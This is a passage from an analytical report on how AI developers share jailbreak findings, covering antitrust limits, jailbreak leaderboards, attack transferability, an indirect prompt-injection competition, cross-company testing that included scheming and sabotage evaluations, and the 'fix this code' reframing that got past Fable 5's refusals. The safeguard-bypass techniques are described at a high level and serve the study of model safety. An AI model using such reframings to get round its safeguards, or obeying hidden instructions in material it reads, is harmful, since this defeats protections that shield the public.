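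Uncertainty about antitrust law may discourage even legal sharing. According to Just Security, company lawyers do not find the law clear enough to let researchers contact their counterparts at a rival directly. Getting an opinion from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission often takes months, and in late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead (2025) argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing that would clearly be beneficial. Delay is most harmful for easy jailbreaks, because if attackers are likely to find one within a month, three weeks of legal review use up most of the warning time.

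It is hard to know how much sharing antitrust law prevents. The evidence consists largely of public statements by developers and off-the-record remarks by their employees, and a company would rather cite legal advice than admit that it wants to keep a finding from a rival. The Just Security article was written by two people who also helped shape a bill that would relax the law. Forum members exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks without any new exemption, so the law seems to have made sharing jailbreaks slower and more formal without stopping it.

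Members of both parties introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in both chambers on July 23. Its supporters argue that the 2015 cybersecurity law does not cover the new risks from AI. They read that law more narrowly than Michael Daniel does. The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about six kinds of AI security risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, a loss of human control over AI, and theft by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

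The bill would cover a universal jailbreak that got a model to help with a biological weapon. It would probably not cover one that made an office assistant leak a customer's files, unless a hostile state was behind it or the leak threatened something like a power grid. The bill defines assistance to include software, data and staff, so developers could share test tools or lend engineers to help a slow member repair a flaw sooner. Both measures would have lowered total costs in the worked model.

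The bill would also require a company to prove that it acted in good faith and that other purposes made up "not more than an insubstantial part" of what it did. The company would need internal controls to keep shared information from being used for anything else. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to make AI less safe overall.

The bill's exemption for sharing information does not allow companies to exchange "price or cost information", which arguably includes red-team budgets. This would make free-riding harder to address, because the bill protects the exchange of findings more clearly than it protects an agreement on how much each member will search, or the checks such an agreement would need. An independent auditor might solve part of the problem by examining each company's budget without showing it to the others.

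According to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, the exemption would cover coordination through the Forum. Google is the only Forum member the sponsors list as an endorser. Representative Bob Latta had already included a similar exemption in an amendment he drafted in June, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted. In September, supporters in the Senate tried to add an exemption to the defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The antitrust agencies could have offered some reassurance without Congress, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, but Just Security wrote in August that they had issued no guidance on AI security.

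### Sharing against distillation

In 2026 some members also began to use the Forum against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but they object when a competitor secretly sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains on the answers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

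Each developer sees only part of a copying campaign. One may notice a group of suspicious accounts, and another may see similar questions arriving from the same network. Companies can compare these clues without revealing much about their own models. They can also compare scrambled versions of the questions, which match only if the originals do.

The members' private interests largely coincide on distillation. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) cites American officials' estimate that copying costs US AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits. A cheap copy of any leading model can take customers from all of them. Just Security adds that if several companies have comparable models, someone trying to copy them may need access to only one. That makes defense against distillation a weakest-link good, the kind for which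 Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free-riding. In contrast, a developer may gain when a rival stays vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Even so, the cooperation was limited. Meserole testified that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. That fits with Bloomberg's report, which described sharing for detection. Rivalry does not explain this restraint very well, because all the members would gain from stopping the copying. The distillation case is therefore better evidence that antitrust law holds developers back than their complaints about sharing in general, although the members stand to benefit if Congress believes that the law restrains them.

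Antitrust authorities also have more reason to be careful here than with jailbreaks. Part of what developers lose to a copier is a gain to customers, who get a similar model for less. In Hirshleifer's terms, the private value of preventing copying is larger than its social value to that extent. Preventing copying also has social benefits. Meserole stressed that a copied model can have the original's capabilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse it once the copier releases it openly. He estimated that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, and blamed distillation for part of the change.

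Copying may also discourage the investment that produces new models, which is Arrow's argument applied to a whole model instead of a single finding. A sponsor of another bill made this point to CyberScoop (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The argument supports protecting developers from copiers, but it doesn't show that they need the same protection when sharing jailbreaks with one another, because a jailbreak gives the recipient a warning rather than a competing product to sell.

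### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate organization to set safety standards, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that they were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

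The new body is modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine its members and answers to a federal agency. The new body would have no such supervisor at first, and Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The developers originally wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised the president against the idea.

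According to a longer account in Chinese by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The organizers had not decided whether it would test models itself. They did not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, although Meta belongs to the Forum's pool.

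These tasks do not include passing findings between developers, so the new body would not replace the pool. Certified auditors could help members enforce an agreement by checking how much each developer searches for flaws and how quickly it repairs them. But if the body's rules on incident reports also covered findings received through the pool, members might share less, as the Forum warned in its brief.

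### How to tell whether the pool reduces search

No public figures show how many findings the members exchange or whether joining the pool changed their search effort. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports through July 2026, and none focuses on either question. The May brief reported that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gave no example or measurement. In November the Forum proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale could help someone count serious findings separately from trivial ones.

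Red-team budgets are the obvious place to start, but they are not enough, because developers in a pool can spend less and stay equally safe, as in the worked model. Spending may also fall because automated testing has become cheaper, or rise because newer models are more dangerous. A useful study would need several measures together:

| Measure, before and after joining | What it would help to show | Main weakness |
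|---|---|---|
| Money, staff hours and computing spent on red-teaming | Whether members search less | A fall may only mean less duplication |
| Contributions by each member that worked on another's model | Who supplies the pool | Withheld findings do not appear |
| Share of flaws that outsiders found before the developer did | Whether coverage has fallen | Depends on how hard outsiders look |
| Time from finding to sharing, and from finding to fix | Whether members hold findings back or repair them slowly | A quick fix may leave the underlying weakness |

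The third measure comes closest to what matters for safety, and overlap between red teams gives another way to estimate it. Suppose one team finds 60 jailbreaks of a model and another, working separately, finds 40, including 30 that the first team also found. The first team therefore found three-quarters of the second team's jailbreaks. If it also found three-quarters of all the jailbreaks that exist, there are about 80 in total, and 10 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. But if the share of jailbreaks a developer's team found fell over repeated exercises after the developer joined a pool, that would be a much better reason for concern than a smaller budget.

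The researchers would also need a comparison group for the members, since AI models and attacks change every few months. The Forum plans to admit more developers, and if they join at different times, a researcher could compare each newcomer with companies still waiting to join. The newcomers would need to start recording their search effort and the flaws outsiders found some months before they received their first shared jailbreak.

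## How far one developer's findings protect another: the 2026 tests of four models

A developer can free-ride only on findings that help protect its own model. The worked model of four developers assumed a figure for transferability, and both the savings from pooling and the damage from free-riding grew with that figure. Since 2025, several groups have tried the same attacks on many developers' models, and their results give some idea of the real figure. The results also suggest that some developers leave well-known flaws unrepaired, a problem that pooling findings can do little to solve.

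### The same attacks on four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published a ranking of the safeguards on four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The testers collected 67 simple jailbreaking techniques, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the testers generated 1,000 at random and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

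The testers used each combination to ask for help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they began with eight requests per area and dropped any combination that failed on more than half of them. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, and those that passed again on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the full set in at least one area.

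| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But a real attacker needs only one, and has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens combinations on eight requests each, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. In the four areas other than biology, this cost was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology it was more than $14,000 for both. The headline that both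 models broke for under $300 therefore holds only for the average cost. The models rank in the same order on both measures.

The $14,000 for the other two models is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. FAR.AI converted a limit of this sort into dollars. The bound applies only to the kind of attack FAR.AI tried. The testers left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's answers, which cost more but can work better against strong safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. All the estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

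The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. When the testers compared their automatic graders with human judgments of 600 answers, the graders marked 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones.

The models were generally weak except in biology. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four. Ten of the expert's combinations had worked in biology on the previous version of Grok, but none of them worked on Grok 4.5, even though it was at least as weak as the previous version in the other four areas. This suggests that SpaceXAI could protect an area when it made the effort.

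### Known defenses that some developers do not use

Along with the ranking, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed attacks can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, though it may still be insecure in other ways. To meet it, FAR.AI recommends several layers of defense, including filters on requests and answers, monitors that check the model's reasoning or internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. Other developers have publicly described defenses that meet the standard and already use them in their products, so the developer of a model that fails could have copied them.

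Even a low standard would be useful, because developers mostly describe their safeguards in their own terms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organization, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

If public techniques break a model and public defenses would have stopped them, the developer's problem is that it did not act on findings already available. The worked model left this problem out because it assumed that developers repair every flaw immediately and at no cost. If a developer with coverage of 90 percent repairs only half of the flaws it learns about, it is protected against 45 percent of flaws. A perfectly run pool that raised coverage to 97.5 percent would add less than 4 percentage points to that protection. Repairing nine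 in ten known flaws, with no change in coverage, would raise it to 81 percent.

Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but months after the Forum's members had begun exchanging jailbreaks, 46 percent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's age doesn't explain the gap. It was older than the other three models, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which FAR.AI tested in the same round, also resisted everything. SpaceXAI is not a member, and its model did worse still. Two companies are too few to show what membership achieves, but sharing jailbreaks had clearly not brought the members' safeguards to the same level.

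Davies, drawing on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, similarly attributed the improvement in safeguards to deliberate investment rather than to models becoming more intelligent. His team could break some developers' latest models in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. Differences within a single model were even larger. One took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

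*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* stresses that every weakness FAR.AI's testers found belongs to a known class of attack with a known defense. But the testers had built their attacks mainly from known techniques, so they were unlikely to find anything else. Such a test can show that a developer hasn't adopted known defenses, but it can't measure how many flaws remain undiscovered. New discoveries matter more for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models resisted all the known techniques, and the jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that there are still some to make. The developers with the weakest safeguards therefore mainly need to adopt known defenses, while those with the strongest mainly need new discoveries.

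Adopting another developer's safeguards also takes more than copying their design. Timm and colleagues note that the strongest safeguards they tested seem to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement. Filters can annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. FAR.AI ranks models only by how hard they are to break, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would do well in that area. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tries to avoid this with the safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

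A developer that weighs annoyed customers against harm to third parties, most of which it will never have to compensate, may well leave a known flaw open. A public ranking might change that decision, though more findings would not. In the worked model, a disclosure penalty made developers search less, because they could avoid embarrassment by not looking. They can't avoid FAR.AI's ranking that way, because outsiders run the tests. FAR.AI also gave frontier developers the unredacted results before publishing, so anyone who later repeated the attacks could see which developers had acted on the results.

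### The spread between developers in late 2026

More recent models differ too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that runs red-teaming competitions, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with a weapon:

| Model, tested in November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
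| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding within about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 49 on GPT-6.2 Astra. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

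These gaps look smaller than FAR.AI's but aren't comparable with them, because Gray Swan estimates how often one attempt succeeds, while FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works repeatedly. A model can fail occasionally without having a flaw that an attacker could reliably exploit. By either measure, though, the least-protected model is much weaker than the best-protected ones.

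### How well attacks carry over

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that attacks can carry over between models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) described how to use open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, to find text that also gets past the safeguards of closed ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) concludes from this and similar work by others that attackers can use open models to prepare attacks on closed ones.

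In recent tests, the success rate of attacks carried over from one model to another varied a lot with the target. *JailBound* (2026) built attacks on a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family and tried them unchanged on others. The attacks succeeded 20.8 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5 percent on GPT-4.1, 36.2 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41.2 percent on a small open Llama model. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed 40 attacks that had worked on one open model. Two Claude models flatly refused 25 and 26 of them, while the OpenAI and Google models flatly refused no more than 4. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, found that the method that carried over best succeeded about 43 percent of the time on average.

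Such rates can make an attack look more successful than it was unless the researchers also report how often the models comply without it. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested images designed on a small model to make other models comply with harmful requests. GPT-5 complied with 26 percent of the requests with the image and 24 percent without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 20 percent with the image and 30 percent without it. So the attack hardly carried over to either model.

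These experiments show what an attacker can do with a small open model. Members of a pool would mostly exchange attacks that had worked on leading models, and a competition run by Gray Swan comes closer to that situation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by hiding instructions in material the models read while working, such as an email or a web page. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The organizers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

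| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks usually transferred from the strongest model to weaker ones but rarely from weak models to strong ones. Even on the model it first broke, an attack often failed when repeated, so 100 percent is the wrong baseline for these rates. The top row is based on only 44 attacks, and participants may have reused ideas that had already worked elsewhere, which would raise the figures. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported the same asymmetry in an earlier competition with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts.

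Transferability therefore depends on which developer sends the finding and which receives it, whereas the worked model treated it as a single number. Suppose two developers would each lose 100 from a missed flaw and pay 10 per unit of search. The stronger developer's findings have a transferability of 0.6 to the weaker one, whose own findings are useless to the stronger. Alone, each buys 2.30 units of search. In a pool, the stronger developer still buys 2.30, and the weaker one cuts back to 0.92. Both keep 90 percent coverage, so the free-riding does no harm here. But the pool saves the weaker developer 13.8 and the stronger one nothing, so the developer with the more useful findings has no reason of its own to share them.

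The competition's organizers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the complete set only to the British and American government institutes. Anthropic therefore received the 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, but the organizers did not pass them to its competitors, even though many of these attacks would also have broken the competitors' models.

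Similar models also share more weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested every pairing of 20 open-weight models and found no highly similar pair in which jailbreaks transferred poorly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found shared weaknesses among models from the same developer. Findings may therefore transfer best between models from the same company, which can use them without pooling findings with other developers.

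### Prompts, methods and defenses

The competition tables record the transfer of exact prompts. Such prompts are the easiest findings to share, because the recipient can run them on its own model the same day, but they also go out of date fastest. Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of any widely circulated prompt.

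The general method behind a prompt lasts longer than the prompt itself. Some of FAR.AI's techniques raised the success rate in every area on both of the weaker models, while others raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of 63 almost identical attacks that worked on 9 models and in 21 of their 41 test situations. A developer that understands the method can generate and test hundreds of variants, so shared methods are more likely than shared prompts to add to its own red-teaming instead of replacing it.

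The worked model depends most on whether a defense trained on one developer's findings also protects another's model. There is much less evidence on this, because the transfer studies measure whether attacks succeed, not whether warnings help. An attack might work on two models but need a different repair in each. Google has argued that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and say, without giving measurements, that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a pool that shared a handful of examples from each class would provide most of the benefit.

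One developer could run a direct test without much difficulty by training its filter on jailbreaks that had worked on another's model, then measuring how many new jailbreaks the filter stopped. It would count new jailbreaks that used the same methods as the training examples separately from those that used different ones. A large improvement on the first group would support Barton-Cooper and Gleave. An improvement on the second would mean that pooled findings protect against attacks nobody in the pool has seen, and that the transferability figures above are too low.

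### How much testers' findings overlap

A pool gives red teams little reason to cut back when they find different flaws, as the four specialized developers did in the worked model. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attacks that worked across models and situations with only small changes. Four of the families each came entirely from one participant, a different person each time, while nine people contributed to the fifth. Without those four people, the competition might have missed most of its widely applicable attacks. The testers' ideas were probably less different than this suggests, because the researchers grouped attacks by similar wording, and two people can express the same idea in different words.

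Skill is also uneven. Of the 4,508 people in Gray Swan's November contest, only 1,179 succeeded even once, so hiring more testers may add little unless they include one of the few who find what others miss.

In FAR.AI's two searches, the expert's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones, but both worked best in much the same areas. Across the ten pairings of an area with one of the two weaker models, the correlation between the two searches' success rates was 0.93. A developer that only wanted to know which areas needed better protection would have learned almost as much from the cheap random search. It would still have needed the expert to learn exactly which attacks to block.

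Researchers have measured overlap more carefully for software bugs, though jailbreaks may overlap to a different degree. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), AI models searched for 95 known security flaws. Four runs of the best model found 65 of them, and one run by each of the four leading models together found 68 on average. Using different models therefore helped only slightly, whereas going from one run to four added 12 to 20 flaws per model. Mixing models did save money, since twelve runs divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, compared with $128 for the best model's four runs. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models made 18 attempts each at six known flaws and found three, one and none. The best model succeeded in only 5 of its attempts.

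A failed search is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find, and a second search of the same model can still be worthwhile. It becomes wasteful once the first team has found the flaw and could have told the second. Developers in a pool can prevent this duplication by sharing findings promptly, without searching less for unknown flaws.

Low overlap also implies that many flaws remain undiscovered. In the earlier example, two independent teams found 60 and 40 jailbreaks, and an overlap of 30 suggested about 80 in total, 10 of which both teams had missed. With an overlap of only 6, the same calculation would give a total of 400, with 306 missed.

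## When one company tests another's model: the 2025 exchange and the Fable 5 shutdown

Because red teams often find different flaws, a developer can learn a lot from letting a competitor test its model, but whether the test helps or harms the developer depends largely on what the competitor does with the results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models, and neither seems to have been harmed. A year later, researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard on Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon told the White House. About a day later, the model was unavailable to all users.

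### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested

The two companies ran their tests in June and July 2025 and published separate reports that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale.

OpenAI (2025) reported that each company ran its own internal tests with few changes and relaxed some of the safeguards on its own models so that they would not interfere. The tests therefore showed more about how the companies had trained their models to behave than about how well the finished products resisted attack. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the public interface for software developers.

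| OpenAI's test | How it worked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Prompts try to make the model reveal a password in its instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Conflicting instructions | A user tries, over several turns, to make the model break its operator's rules | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored somewhat better than the Claude models |
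| Math tutor | A user tries to talk a tutor into giving away the answer | o3 and o4-mini did very well; Sonnet 4 without reasoning easily beat Opus 4 with it |
| Factual questions without web access | The model may answer or decline | The Claude models declined as many as 70% of questions; OpenAI's answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 staged tasks that tempt the model to deceive, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the two companies |

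OpenAI warned against treating these results as a ranking, partly because it had developed many of the tests against its own models. For the second test, OpenAI took conversations that human red-teamers had found while testing particular OpenAI models and replayed them word for word on Claude. Prompts written for one model often fail when reused verbatim on another, so such a test makes the other company's model look stronger than it is.

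The jailbreak test was more useful to Anthropic. Both Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about how people did something in the past. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted that trick but sometimes answered requests written in a simple code. A company that tested only for its own model's weak points could easily have missed the other model's.

OpenAI also checked many of the apparent failures by hand. It concluded that most of the gap between its reasoning models and Claude in the jailbreak test came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which often marked a polite change of subject as a failure. A company that wanted to embarrass its rival could have published the raw scores without this check.

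Anthropic focused on how models behave in long simulated situations. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than expected to help with harmful requests, although the tester often had to repeat the request or give a flimsy excuse, such as doing research. VentureBeat reports that these two models and o4-mini gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. The o3 model cooperated with misuse less than any other model, including Anthropic's own, but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic also reported that its Claude models were better at subtle sabotage. Each company thus published some results that favored its competitor, which makes both reports more believable.

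### Why the two companies agreed

Both companies said they had learned from the exchange. Anthropic said OpenAI's results had helped it understand its own models' limitations, and that testing OpenAI's models had improved its tools. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of how models behave in unusual situations, such as whether they would report wrongdoing by a user's employer. Otherwise, it wrote mostly that Anthropic's results had confirmed its existing research priorities. Anthropic gave the best reason for the exchange when it wrote that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful tests.

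An example with invented numbers shows how far reciprocity could explain the agreement. Suppose a round of tests costs the tester 2, and the results are worth 10 to the company whose model was tested, because it can fix the problems they reveal. If the tester shares the results only with that company, it has spent 2 for a competitor's benefit. It will do that only if the competitor tests its model in return, and then each company comes out 8 ahead.

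Publishing the results can make the exchange a loss for one company. Suppose bad results also move customers worth 4 from the tested company to the tester. If both publish and the results are about equally bad, these losses cancel out and each company still gains 8. But if one company's model does much worse, and it loses customers worth 12 while winning only 2, it ends up with a net loss of 2 and would have done better to refuse. Public exchanges should therefore appeal most to developers who expect similar results, and least to those with the weakest safeguards, even though they have the most to learn.

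OpenAI and Anthropic were well matched in this sense, and they also kept the stakes low. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, so when the reports came out on August 27, customers could discount the bad news about its older models. Both companies also gained a reputation for openness. Reciprocity probably helped, but disclosure carried little penalty for it to offset.

OpenAI wrote that better shared tools would make "future iterations" easier, which suggests that it was considering a repeat, but none seems to have been published. If the gains had been large, the companies would presumably have wanted to test each new generation of models this way. They may be testing one another's models privately, or may rely more on government institutes and other outside testers, whose results are less likely to be suspected of being influenced by rivalry.

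### Amazon's report and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

Amazon's researchers looked for a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security firm, who summarized it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source programs with known flaws, along with new code containing planted flaws, and asked it to review them for security issues. It refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then turned its output by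 hand into scripts that tested the patches. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may not contradict Moussouris, because a good test of a patch attempts the attack the patch should stop.

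Amazon took its report to the government on the evening of June 11. The account of the next day in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, together with Anthropic's own statements, gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11, evening | Amazon describes the jailbreak to administration officials |
| June 11–12 | At least five other companies also call officials |
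| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

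Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls the order the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

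### The administration's account and Amazon's silence

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's cyber capabilities. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

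Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. One told Politico, in a remark that IAPP reproduces, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic's side says the government described no specific threat in either the afternoon call or the letter that followed. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed for a withdrawal without explaining what they feared.

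The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied that this was connected to the order, but Senator Mark Warner, in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, questioned whether security concerns were really behind it. Because the order may have had several motives, the case is a poor guide to how the government would treat the next jailbreak.

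Amazon has said little beyond a spokesperson's statement that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations. Nolan cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon may have been responding to a request rather than raising the concern itself. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Trump approved the decision soon afterwards. Kahn wrote that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable or when it first told Anthropic.

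### How serious was the jailbreak?

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. In the company's later, fuller tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic also asked eight models for code to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight produced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

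By this measure, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. But the comparison doesn't fully answer Sacks, who was worried about the abilities behind the safeguard. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a similar threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. If an attacker could use one request to get past Fable's safeguards and gain access to some of that extra ability, a different request might give access to more of it.

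Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, such as ordinary bug-hunting, to leave a margin around the requests it feared most. A user could therefore get past the classifiers on a request in this margin without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique had done only this and had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing before release.

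Moussouris agreed with Anthropic and went further. She did not consider the technique a bypass, because defenders need to ask a model to fix bugs and write tests for the fixes. Her opinion deserves weight because she helped write the international standards for handling reports of software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

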